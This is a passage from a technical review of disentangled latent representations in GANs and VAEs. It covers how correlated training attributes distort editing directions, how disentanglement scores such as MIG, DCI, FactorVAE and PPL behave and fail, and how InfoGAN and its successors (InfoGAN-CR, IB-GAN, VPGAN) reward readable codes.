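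*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) does not assume that factors are independent. Instead, it rewards codes whose parts still give valid images when recombined. On Shapes3D, correlating one, two or three pairs of factors lowered DCI, a standard disentanglement score with a maximum of 1, from 0.84 to about 0.80. The small drop is encouraging, but it is less than the spread between the three training runs. DCI also averages over all the factors, so a mixed pair can go unnoticed, as it did in Träuble and colleagues' study.

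### Refilling the sparse regions

The other solution is to stop matching the skewed data. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) trained VAEs on 60,000 handwritten digits in which every example of a given digit had the same colour. When ordinary models redrew digits in new colours, they sometimes produced the familiar colour or the wrong digit. With 600 extra examples, partly labelled and including new pairings, their model learned to generate every combination of digit and colour.

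Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SC2GAN*, tried something similar on a StyleGAN2 already trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs. They generated 500,000 images and used classifiers to label each one for gender, smile, glasses, age, lipstick and beard. They measured the correlation between every pair of attributes with a statistic designed for yes-or-no labels, which would be 0.84 for the hair example. Pairs such as age and glasses were clearly correlated in both the photographs and the generated images. For each attribute, they averaged the 1,000 faces that the classifier rated most confidently, and the averages showed the same links. Men with lipstick and women with beards were rare.

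When most of the old people in the training data wear glasses, most of the codes for old people in W also belong to people with glasses. A boundary fitted between young and old codes is then close to the boundary for glasses, so moving along the age direction also adds glasses. Subtracting the glasses direction from the age direction doesn't fix this, because it removes most of the intended change in age too.

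Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead added codes for the missing faces:

1. They fitted the usual editing direction in W.
2. They applied it to only some of the generator's 18 layers, which changes a smaller part of the image and can produce rare combinations, such as an old face without glasses.
3. For each such image, they searched for a single code in W that reproduces it.
4. They added these codes to the original ones and fitted the direction again.

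They did this with two existing methods for finding directions, including one by Shen, Gu and colleagues. To measure the side effects, they took faces near each classifier's decision boundary, moved them in nine equal steps, and compared the change in the target attribute with the average change in the others. For both methods and every attribute, the new directions caused smaller side effects for the same change in the target. Ageing a face no longer added glasses, and making a face more feminine no longer made it smile. Adding more of the new codes reduced the side effects further. Simply picking the rare faces out of the 500,000 helped less because there were few of them. Editing along the resulting direction also made images unnaturally dark.

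This is good evidence that skewed samples distort the fitted directions, but weaker evidence about the generator. The generator's weights never changed, so random codes still produce the same skewed mix of faces. W contained codes for the rare faces, which suggests that the generator had learned more combinations than it usually produces. A direct test would train the same architecture on balanced and unbalanced photographs and compare the codes. Another weakness is that the same kind of classifier both selected the training faces and measured the result. If glasses raise its age estimate, both steps share the error.

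Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) found the same leakage in *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*. When they used a text-driven editor to add a fringe to photographs of men, a combination that is rare in the data, the edit also added make-up and made the faces more feminine. Restricting the edit to the four layers that mainly control hair and mid-sized facial features gave cleaner pictures. The paper also reports that changes in the gender and make-up layers fell to "near zero", but this means little because the method sets those changes to zero.

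Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, edited facial muscle movements. These often occur together, as when people raise the inner and the outer eyebrow. The researchers used a diffusion autoencoder, which is a diffusion model with an editable latent code, rather than a GAN. When they fitted the direction for one movement, they took the labels of the others into account, and they subtracted directions for unwanted attributes such as glasses. The average correlation between movements fell from 0.16 in real photographs to 0.09 in the edited and synthetic ones. Training a detector with the added images made it less likely to report one movement just because another was present, and such false alarms fell from about 14% to 6.5%. Subtraction removed all of the overlap between movements, including some that is physically plausible,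 and the researchers warn that it can weaken the intended edit when two attributes really overlap.

Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, changed the target distribution. In CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, blonde hair is more common among women than in the set as a whole. The researchers trained a model to transform the distribution of women's photographs into one where hair colour has the same frequencies as in the whole set. For sex and hair length, the corresponding target would be the right-hand column of the table above, where 40% of women and 40% of men have long hair. A separated code could match that target exactly. But the method's theory requires every combination to occur with at least a minimum probability, so it would not apply to a training set with no long-haired men.

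## How entanglement is measured

Shen, Gu and colleagues compared pairs of editing directions, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues tracked the side effects of edits. Both approaches cover only a few chosen attributes, so researchers prefer a single score for the latent code when comparing whole models. Some scores compare the code with factors whose true values are known, and these usually need an encoder to turn images back into codes. Others need only the generator, so they suit GANs better, but a good score is harder to interpret.

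### Scores that need known factors

Photographs don't come with a complete list of their factors, so researchers usually compute these scores on artificial images that a program draws from chosen factor values. The standard set is dSprites, which DeepMind researchers released in 2017. It contains 737,280 images of 64 × 64 pixels, each showing a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shapes appear in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the five factors (shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position) are independent.

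Locatello and colleagues wrote their own versions of six scores so they could run them all on the same models. The descriptions below follow those versions.

The BetaVAE score tests whether fixing a factor leaves a recognisable trace in the code:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as size, and fix it at a random value.
2. Draw two batches of 64 images with that size, letting everything else vary.
3. Encode the images, pair them up across the batches, and average the absolute differences between the codes in each pair.
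4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor had the fixed value.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new averages. If one coordinate stores size and nothing else, its average difference is zero whenever size is fixed, so the classifier can tell that size was the fixed factor. However, a code that ignores one factor completely can also get a perfect score of 1, because the classifier can identify that factor by elimination.

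The FactorVAE score closes this loophole. It takes one batch of 64 images that share the same value of one factor and finds the coordinate whose variance within the batch is smallest relative to its usual variance. Over many batches, it matches each coordinate to the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate was picked, and the score is how often this rule gives the right factor. A score of 1 still allows some mixing. After the 10-degree rotation described earlier, fixing hair length lowers one coordinate's variance to 3% of normal but the other's only to 97%, so the rule would almost never fail and the mixed code would score 1.

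The other four scores start from a table with a row for each factor and a column for each coordinate, without fixing any factor. Each entry measures how closely its factor and coordinate are related.

The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information, estimated from 10,000 images after sorting each coordinate's values into 20 bins. For each factor, it takes the gap between the two highest entries in the row:

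$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{j_k}; y_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(z_j; y_k)}{H(y_k)}$$

Here K is the number of factors, y_k is the k-th factor, z_{j_k} is the coordinate that has the most information about it, and H(y_k) is the factor's entropy, the uncertainty about its value. A perfect score of 1 means that, for every factor, one coordinate determines its value and the other coordinates have no information about it.

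Modularity uses the same table but works down the columns. If y_{k_j} is the factor that coordinate z_j has the most information about, and d is the number of coordinates, then

$$\text{modularity} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( 1 - \frac{\sum_{k \neq k_j} I(z_j; y_k)^2}{(K-1)\, I(z_j; y_{k_j})^2} \right)$$

A score of 1 means that each coordinate has information about only one factor. The information may be slight, and several coordinates may share a factor.

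DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. For each factor, the researcher trains a model built from many small decision trees to predict the factor from the whole code, and the table records how much the model relies on each coordinate. The disentanglement score is

$$\text{DCI} = \sum_{j} \rho_j \,(1 - H_j)$$

where H_j is the entropy of column j after scaling its entries to add up to 1, measured so that its maximum is 1, and ρ_j is the column's share of the whole table. A score of 1 means that each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. Completeness does the same along the rows, so it reaches 1 when one coordinate is enough to predict each factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

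The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score uses a linear model to predict each factor from one coordinate at a time, then averages the gap between the best and second-best coordinates' prediction scores across factors. A large gap means that one coordinate predicts the factor much better than any other. Even an ideal code can score below 1, because guessing among dSprites' three shapes from a useless coordinate is still correct a third of the time.

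### One code, several scores

The hair example in the previous section shows how far these scores can differ. In the first of its two codes, u₁ determines the sex, and u₂ then gives long hair to 10% of men and 70% of women. Overall, 40% of faces have long hair, so hair length has an entropy of 0.971 bits.

Knowing u₂ determines the hair length except when u₂ is between 0.1 and 0.7, where the hair length depends on the sex. This leaves one bit of uncertainty for 60% of faces, so the mutual information between u₂ and hair length is 0.971 − 0.6 = 0.371 bits. Knowing u₁ determines the sex, which leaves 0.675 bits of uncertainty about hair length, so the mutual information between u₁ and hair length is 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits.

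| Factor | Entropy | Information in u₁ | Information in u₂ | Gap ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 0.971 | 0.296 | 0.371 | 0.08 |
| Sex | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The MIG is 0.54, the average of the last column. It averages a perfect gap for sex with almost no gap for hair, so it doesn't mean that both factors are half separated. The perfect gap is also misleading, because u₁, the coordinate for sex, also changes the hair of 60% of faces. MIG computes this gap from the entries in the row for sex, so the gap depends on whether u₂ also has information about sex, but not on whether u₁ is also tied to hair.

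The alternative code, which decides the hair first, has a gap of 1 for hair and 0.10 for sex, which average to 0.55. The two codes have nearly the same MIG, although they mix the factors in opposite coordinates. Someone who wants to change sex without changing the hair would need the second code, but the average does not show this.

The same table gives a modularity of 0.96. Column u₂ scores 1 because u₂ alone has no information about sex, and column u₁ scores 1 − 0.296² = 0.91. Putting the table into the DCI formula gives 0.40, because that formula gives more weight to u₁, whose column is mixed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested similar combinations of tables and formulas to separate the effects of the two. They point out that MIG and SAP measure completeness, since neither drops when one coordinate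 captures several factors.

### Scores that need only a generator

Karras and colleagues could not apply the existing scores to StyleGAN because those scores required an encoder, and their baseline, an ordinary GAN, had none. They did not want to put effort into training one because it would not be part of the generator. The encoder's errors would also have affected the score.

The table-based scores can be computed without an encoder. A researcher can draw random codes, generate the images and label them with classifiers, which gives pairs of codes and factor values. The classifiers' mistakes then affect the scores. Karras and colleagues instead proposed two new measures.

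**Perceptual path length (PPL)** measures how much the image changes for a tiny step in latent space. It builds on an observation by Samuli Laine, one of StyleGAN's developers, that a straight path between two codes can pass through images with features that neither end has. A path between two faces without glasses might pass through a face with them. In the input space Z, the definition is

$$\text{PPL} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t)),\ G(\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t + \epsilon))\big) \right]$$

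The codes z₁ and z₂ are random, t is a random position between 0 and 1 on the path from one to the other, and ε is 0.0001. The function slerp (spherical interpolation) follows an arc instead of a straight line, because Karras and colleagues normalise their input codes to a fixed length. The distance d compares an image-recognition network's representations of the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. For small steps, d grows with the square of the step size, and dividing by ε² cancels this dependence. The average covers 100,000 samples, and face images are cropped to leave out the background.

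In W, the learned intermediate space, codes have no fixed length, so the path is a straight line. That line can cross regions that no input code maps to, where the generator has had no training. Karras and colleagues therefore also report a version that measures only at the ends of the path.

**Linear separability** measures whether flat boundaries can divide the latent space by attribute. Karras and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 40 yes-or-no attributes labelled in CelebA, such as male or female. For each attribute, they classified 200,000 generated images and discarded the half with the least confident results. They then fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the two groups and computed the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains about the classifier's label Y once one knows which side X of the boundary the code is on. The score is

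$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1, which means every boundary predicts its attribute without error. The score rises exponentially with the total remaining uncertainty, so 0.1 nats for each of the 40 attributes would give a score of e⁴, or about 55. Karras and colleagues write that neither of their measures needs known factors, but this one needs labelled photographs to train the classifiers.

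**Variation predictability** needs no labels. In *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020) reason that if each coordinate has one clear effect, a few examples should be enough to learn which coordinate produced a given change. They generate 10,000 pairs of images whose codes differ in a single coordinate and subtract one image of each pair from the other. They then train a network to identify the changed coordinate from the difference, using 1% of the pairs on simple datasets and 10% on CelebA. The score is the network's accuracy on the remaining pairs, averaged over three repetitions. Guessing would score 1 divided by the number of coordinates.

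### What a good score can hide

PPL measures smoothness, which is not the same as disentanglement. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, give the example G(z) = βz³, a generator with a single coordinate. It has nothing to entangle, yet its PPL can be as bad as one likes. To see this, let the output be a single number, let d be the squared difference, and measure at the start of a straight path from z₁ to z₂. The output changes at a rate of 3βz₁² per unit of z, and the path covers z₂ − z₁, so

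$$\text{PPL} = \mathbb{E}\big[(3\beta z_1^2)^2 (z_2 - z_1)^2\big] = 9\beta^2 \cdot 18 = 162\,\beta^2$$

Doubling β therefore quadruples the PPL, although β only stretches the output. Peebles and colleagues used this example to show that their training penalty, which targets interactions between coordinates, does not simply optimise PPL. In their experiments, a smaller penalty also did not generally go with a lower PPL.

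PPL can also be misleadingly low. A generator that returns the same face for every code has a PPL of zero, the best possible value. That generator would have a poor FID, but one that ignores only a few factors might not.

A more serious problem is that rotating the latent space changes neither PPL in Z nor linear separability. If A is a rotation, slerp(Az₁, Az₂; t) = A slerp(z₁, z₂; t), and Az has the same distribution as z, so the generators G(z) and G(Az) have exactly the same PPL in Z. Linear separability stays the same because the flat boundaries rotate with the codes. The toy generator for hair length and pose therefore has the same two scores before and after its 45-degree rotation. At best, these metrics can detect direction-level disentanglement, but not axis-aligned disentanglement.

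Linear separability can also miss overlap between directions. In the continuous version of the hair example, femininity = z₁ and hair length = 0.84z₁ + 0.54z₂. A flat boundary divides the codes perfectly for each feature, so the score is 1. But the direction perpendicular to the hair boundary has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the femininity direction, so moving along the hair direction also changes femininity.

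Variation predictability depends on the axes because it changes one coordinate at a time, but any consistent effect can score well, even one that mixes factors. In the rotated toy generator, raising one coordinate always lengthens the hair and turns the head one way, while raising the other lengthens the hair and turns the head the other way. A few image pairs could be enough for a network to learn to tell these effects apart, so the mixed code would score close to 100%. The measure relies on the expectation that mixed patterns are harder to learn from few examples when there are dozens of coordinates and factors.

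Zhu and colleagues tested their measure, variation predictability, by training VAEs with many settings and comparing it with the FactorVAE score. The correlation was 0.82 on Shapes3D and 0.56 on dSprites. On dSprites, the models with the strongest penalties tended not to encode shape and rotation, while keeping position and size well separated. Their variation predictability was still high because the measure is computed without a list of the true factors, so missing factors don't lower it. Leaving these models out raised the correlation to 0.79.

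Distortion, a later score that also needs no labels, measures how much the generator's main directions of change differ from one part of the latent space to another.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out how the scores behave on trained models, Locatello and colleagues ran six methods on seven datasets. Each method adds a penalty to a VAE's training loss to encourage independent coordinates. They trained each method on each dataset at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength (the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices), for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same network architecture and a ten-dimensional code. The datasets were dSprites, three noisier versions of it, and three sets of rendered or photographed objects.

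All the scores except modularity ranked the models in broadly similar orders. The agreement was strong on dSprites and two of its variants but mild on the other four datasets. The BetaVAE score agreed most closely with the FactorVAE score, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

The longer version of the study, with more than 14,000 models, includes two models whose traversals on Shapes3D look about equally well separated. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the model with the lower MIG might even be better. Filling the table differently, for example with mutual information instead of decision trees, also changed the ranking. The researchers recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both kinds of table. When they computed the scores twice,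 the results were much the same with 10,000 labelled images but much less stable with 100.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed. A paper that reports only its best run, or only a few seeds, can therefore easily show an improvement that is due to chance.

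Locatello and colleagues then looked for a way to pick the good models without labels. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Next they chose settings on one dataset with labels and used them on another. They counted how often the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly picked one:

| Chosen using | Same dataset | Different dataset |
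|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random picking would give about 50%, so settings that worked on one dataset were little help in choosing settings for another. ModelCentrality, a later method for choosing among trained models without labels, addresses this problem for GANs too.

Higher scores also did not reliably mean that a later classifier needed fewer labelled examples.

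All of these models were VAEs, so the results apply only indirectly to GANs. MIG and DCI can still be computed for a GAN, since they need only codes and factor values. Random seeds probably matter for GANs too, because an ordinary GAN's starting weights do not favour separated codes over rotated ones. But the 37% and 59% figures come from six VAE penalties on small images, and a GAN's architecture might have a much larger effect than any of those penalties.

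### Correlated factors and oversized codes

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports five disentanglement scores for an ordinary VAE trained on Shapes3D, averaged over three seeds: 0.77 for FactorVAE, 0.67 for DCI, 0.23 for BetaVAE, 0.07 for SAP and 0.04 for MIG. The scores differ partly because they use different scales. Shapes3D has six factors, so guessing gives about 0.17 on the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores, which measure accuracy, but 0 on MIG. The gap between FactorVAE and BetaVAE is harder to explain, because the two scores rest on nearly the same experiment and agreed closely in the 12,000-model study. A difference in implementation could be responsible.

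Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes built by formula instead of by training, so they knew the right answer in advance. They looked mainly at DCI disentanglement and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with a different coordinate and averages the correlations. MCC was the most common choice in the 62 papers on related theory that they reviewed. Of these papers, 25 used MCC, two used DCI and none used MIG.

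In tests, correlated factors pushed MCC and DCI in opposite directions. As the correlation between the factors approaches 1, the MCC of a mixed code rises towards 1, because a blend of two nearly identical factors correlates strongly with both. DCI falls close to zero even when the mixing is moderate, so it can no longer distinguish a usable code from a worthless one. The summary of the tests also lists MIG as sensitive to correlation. These failures matter for photographs, but they do not show up on datasets with independent factors, such as dSprites.

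An entangled code can also score higher if it has more coordinates than factors. Joshi and colleagues mixed the factors linearly into codes of different sizes. DCI was about 0.42 when the code had 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors and about 0.80 when it had ten times as many, even though the factors were still mixed. A StyleGAN code has 512 coordinates, nearly 13 times the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, so a high DCI score would be weak evidence of separation.

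Small samples make this worse. A code of pure noise with half as many coordinates as test images had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues advise keeping the number of coordinates below a tenth of the number of images, which for 512 coordinates means more than 5,120 labelled images. They also recommend computing every score on a random code of the same size, to see how much of the result is noise. They did not use trained codes, so their experiments show that these errors can happen but not how often they distort published comparisons.

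*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-based measurement exclusivity (T-MEX), a score designed for factors that depend on each other. For each coordinate and factor, a statistical test checks whether they are still related once the values of all the other factors are known. The score is the number of test results that differ from the expected pattern, such as one factor per coordinate, so 0 is perfect.

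The tests sometimes detect relations that don't exist, so even a perfect code usually scores above 0. With 40 factors and 40 coordinates, 1,560 pairs should show no relation, and tests at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag up to 78 of them on average. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for running many tests on the same data.

T-MEX resembles Almudévar and Ortega's criterion, which also looks for information left over once a factor is known. In the continuous hair example, such a test disagrees with a traversal. Solving the example's equations for the code gives z₁ = femininity and z₂ = (hair length − 0.84 × femininity)/0.54. The coordinate z₁ passes the test because, once femininity is known, it has no further information about hair length. But z₂ fails because, at any given hair length, it still depends on femininity. In a traversal, moving z₁ changes both features, while moving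 z₂ changes only the hair. The results differ because the test examines the step from image to code and a traversal examines the step from code to image. When factors are correlated, a coordinate can involve a single factor in one of these steps and several in the other. Portrait editing uses the step from code to image, so for that purpose T-MEX would pass the wrong coordinate, z₁, which changes both features.

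## Rewarding codes that can be read back from the image

The GAN objective does not reward a disentangled code, so one remedy is to add a term that does. InfoGAN (Chen et al., 2016) rewards the generator when a second network can predict from an image the code that produced it. Most later methods for disentangling GANs during training either extend this idea or use InfoGAN as a baseline.

### How InfoGAN works

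InfoGAN splits the generator's input into noise, z, which supplies detail that nobody expects to interpret, and a few codes, c, each of which the designer hopes will control one factor. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used 62 noise variables, one code with ten equally likely settings, and two continuous codes, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

An ordinary GAN could ignore c and still match the data. InfoGAN discourages this by rewarding mutual information between the codes and the image x = G(z, c):

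$$\min_G \max_D \; V - \lambda\, I(c;\, G(z,c))$$

The weight λ sets the size of the reward. Computing I exactly requires P(c|x), the probability of each code given the image, which is out of reach for a neural network. Chen and colleagues therefore add a network Q, which takes an image and outputs an estimate Q(c|x), and use it to derive a lower bound. The derivation starts from the definition of mutual information, in which H is entropy:

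$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c \mid x)$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the code that remains after seeing the image. Written out as an average, it gives

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log P(c' \mid x)]$$

Now log P can be split into log(P/Q) + log Q. The average of the first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q:

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log Q(c' \mid x)]\Big]$$

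This divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only lower the total:

$$I(c;x) \ge H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log Q(c' \mid x)]$$

One obstacle remains, because the average still runs over codes drawn from the unknown P(c|x). But each generated image came from a known code. Drawing a code and then making an image from it produces the same distribution of pairs as drawing an image first and then a code from P(c|x). The known code can therefore stand in for c′, and the bound becomes

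$$L_I(G,Q) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] \le I(c;x)$$

This is easy to estimate: draw a code, generate an image, and see how much probability Q gives to the right code. The full objective is

$$\min_{G,Q} \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, L_I(G,Q)$$

The closer Q comes to the true P(c|x), the tighter the bound. For a continuous code, Q outputs a normal distribution. If its variance is fixed at 1, maximising log Q is the same as minimising the squared error between the true code and Q's estimate. Q adds little computation, because in most of the experiments it shares all its convolutional layers with the discriminator and adds only a final layer.

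### What it learned

For the ten-way code on MNIST, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If Q gave the right setting a probability of 0.9 every time, the bound would be 2.30 + ln 0.9 = 2.20. It can reach 2.30 only if Q is certain and right about every image. In training, the bound rose quickly to about 2.30. When Chen and colleagues trained Q alongside an ordinary GAN, without rewarding the generator, they found little information about the code in the images, as measured by the bound.

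The ten settings mostly corresponded to the ten digits. Chen and colleagues matched each setting to a digit and used the code to classify MNIST images, with an error rate of 5%, although training had used no labels. One continuous code controlled the slant of the digits and the other their width. As these codes varied, the generator also adjusted the thickness and style of the strokes to keep the digits looking natural, so even these codes changed more than one feature.

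The digits may have been easy to find because they form separate clusters. If the ten-way code had divided the images by slant instead, many digits would have fallen near a border between two slants, where Q's predictions would have been uncertain. Choosing ten settings also helped. Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2022) point out in *HSIC-InfoGAN* that the design assumes the number of classes is known.

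On other datasets, codes came to control the pose and lighting of rendered faces, the rotation and width of chairs, and glasses, hairstyle and emotion in CelebA. The evidence is a set of traversals. For the faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and showed the run that looked most like earlier results obtained with labels. They also tuned the settings separately for each factor, with a λ of 10 for chair rotation and 0.05 for chair width. Both choices required knowing in advance which factors to look for.

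### Readable codes can still be mixed

The reward depends only on whether Q can recover the codes. Suppose a generator of digits has two ten-way codes, with c₁ choosing the digit and c₂ choosing one of ten slants. A second generator computes, counting round from 9 to 0,

digit = c₁ + c₂ and slant = c₁ + 2c₂.

Raising either code by one step now changes both the digit and the slant. But c₂ equals slant minus digit, and c₁ equals twice the digit minus the slant, so Q can still recover both codes from the image. Each combination of digit and slant comes from exactly one pair of codes, so the two generators produce the same images equally often. Both receive the maximum reward, 2 × ln 10 = 4.61 nats.

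The same is true of any invertible mixing that preserves the distribution of the codes, including the functions in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2020) notes that even a fully entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) makes the same objection about rotations, which a reward for informative or independent codes cannot detect.

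Liu and colleagues removed Q, the network InfoGAN uses to predict codes from images, but the codes were still entangled. They measured dependence directly by checking, within batches of 100 images, whether images with similar codes also look similar. Their MNIST traversals were broadly comparable to InfoGAN's, but changing one continuous code, which mostly controlled thickness, also turned some 0s into 8s and some 3s into 5s.

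Lin and colleagues attribute part of InfoGAN's success to the restricted form of Q, which treats the errors in different codes as independent and gives each a variance of 1. Without the fixed variance, the reward for a continuous code has no upper limit, because a code that Q can read exactly carries infinite information. The restriction keeps the reward finite and favours generators for which the uncertainty left about each code, given the image, is unrelated to the uncertainty about the others. To test the restriction, Lin and colleagues trained a standard InfoGAN on dSprites for 25 passes through the data, then let Q output a full covariance matrix. The FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value with five codes, and training soon broke down. This shows that InfoGAN needs the restriction for stability, but it doesn't show that the restriction separates the factors.

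### Comparing pairs of images

InfoGAN-CR, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, adds a test that resembles a traversal. The CR stands for contrastive regulariser:

1. Pick one of the k codes at random, say code i.
2. Generate two images that share the value of code i but have different random values for the other codes.
3. Show both images to a new network, H, which outputs a probability for each of the k codes.
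4. Reward both H and the generator when H gives a high probability to code i.

The full objective is

$$\min_{G,H,Q} \max_D \; V - \lambda L_I(G,Q) - \alpha L_c(G,H), \qquad L_c = \mathbb{E}\big[\log H_i(x,x')\big]$$

where x and x′ are the two images and H_i is the probability that H gives to the shared code. Lin and colleagues prove that, with the best possible H, L_c equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the k kinds of pair, minus log k. With five codes, it ranges from −1.61, when all kinds of pair look alike, to 0, when H can always identify the shared code.

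The generator therefore benefits from giving each code a visible effect that H can tell apart from the others. In one test, the researchers began with easy pairs, in which every unshared code differed by at least 1.9 on its scale from −1 to 1, and later dropped this requirement. This worked better than using either kind of pair throughout. They also found the InfoGAN reward necessary, because a generator trained with L_c alone produced only a narrow range of images.

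In principle, though, the new term doesn't favor separated codes any more than the old one did. With the mixed generator of digits, an ideal H could work out both codes for each image and check which one matched, so it would score just as well as with the separated generator. Any advantage for separated codes has to come from H being a limited network, which probably learns to spot two digits with the same slant more easily than two digits with the same value of 2 × digit − slant.

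### How much came from better training

In earlier comparisons, InfoGAN scored well below methods based on VAEs, with a reported FactorVAE score of 0.59 on dSprites. Lin and colleagues raised this to 0.82 by changing how the same implementation was trained, without adding a new reward. They replaced the Wasserstein loss, an alternative GAN objective, with the original GAN loss, changed the learning rates, applied spectral normalisation (which limits how sharply each layer of the discriminator responds to its input), and used five continuous codes instead of four continuous and one discrete. They did not report the effect of each change separately. Adding the contrastive term raised the score further, to 0.88.

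| Model on dSprites | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, as first reported | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, changed implementation | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| FactorVAE, strongest penalty | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The implementation accounts for about four fifths of the total gain in FactorVAE score (0.23 of 0.29), about 63% of the gain in DCI and about 53% of the gain in MIG. These shares are approximate because the first row combines results from other groups. The last row is a VAE that penalises dependence between codes, from the paper that introduced the FactorVAE score. InfoGAN-CR beat it on that score but not on DCI or MIG.

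Lin and colleagues took InfoGAN models after 25 passes through dSprites and continued training them with and without the contrastive term. Averaged over ten trials, the score jumped when the term was present. An earlier version of their paper reported average scores of 0.83 for the changed InfoGAN and 0.90 for InfoGAN-CR over 12 runs. In 50 new runs, the averages fell to 0.82 and 0.88 because a few models separated the factors very badly under InfoGAN and did not recover after the contrastive term was added.

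InfoGAN-CR had an advantage over the VAEs because it used exactly five codes for dSprites' five factors. Zhu and colleagues point out that models usually have more codes than factors. Nobody knows the right number of codes for photographs.

### Limiting the information

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *IB-GAN*, describe a method that limits how much information the image can carry about the input. The name refers to the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping only the useful part of a signal. It inserts a random layer r between the input z and the image, so that z produces r and r produces x. Whatever the image reveals about z must pass through r, so I(z; x) is at most I(z; r). This second quantity has an upper bound that is easy to compute, which gives the objective

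$$\min_{G,q,e}\max_D \; V - \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid x)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(r \mid z)\,\|\,N(0,I))\big]$$

Here q predicts z from the image, as Q does in InfoGAN, and e is the network that maps z to a normal distribution for each coordinate of r. The last term penalizes the information that r carries about z. With β = 0, the method reduces to InfoGAN. With β = 1, the penalty was so strong that r carried almost no information about z, and the model behaved like an ordinary GAN.

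The useful code is r, whose coordinates have independent noise. If the coordinates carry different amounts of information, their noise levels also differ. Rotating r would then make the noise correlated, and the network e cannot produce correlated noise. The model therefore favors some axes over others, which InfoGAN's reward does not do. It has no such preference among coordinates with equal noise, so two factors that need the same precision, such as horizontal and vertical position, could still be mixed.

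On dSprites, IB-GAN used five of the ten coordinates in r, for rotation, shape, size, and horizontal and vertical position. Its FactorVAE score averaged 0.80 over ten seeds, compared with 0.61 for InfoGAN and 0.40 for an ordinary GAN. Scores were highest with β between 0.071 and 0.212, but finding that range required knowing the true factors. Image quality did not suffer on CelebA, where IB-GAN's FID was 7.4, compared with 9.3 for InfoGAN and 8.4 for the ordinary GAN.

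### Predicting which coordinate changed

Zhu and colleagues proposed the variation-predictability score, described in the previous section, together with a training loss based on the same idea. It rewards the generator when a network, q, can tell which coordinate, d, differs between the codes of two images, so the pairs are the opposite of InfoGAN-CR's. The reward is the mutual information I(x₁, x₂; d), which the researchers estimate with the same kind of lower bound as InfoGAN's:

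$$L_{vp} = H(d) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(d \mid x_1, x_2)\big]$$

They called the resulting model VPGAN and trained it on CelebA. One version fed all the codes into the first layer, and another fed different codes into different layers.

| Model on CelebA | Variation predictability (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| InfoGAN, λ = 0.001 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| VPGAN, codes in the first layer | 64.5 | 32.8 |
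| VPGAN, codes in several layers | 70.3 | 56.9 |
| FactorVAE | 75.0 | 73.9 |

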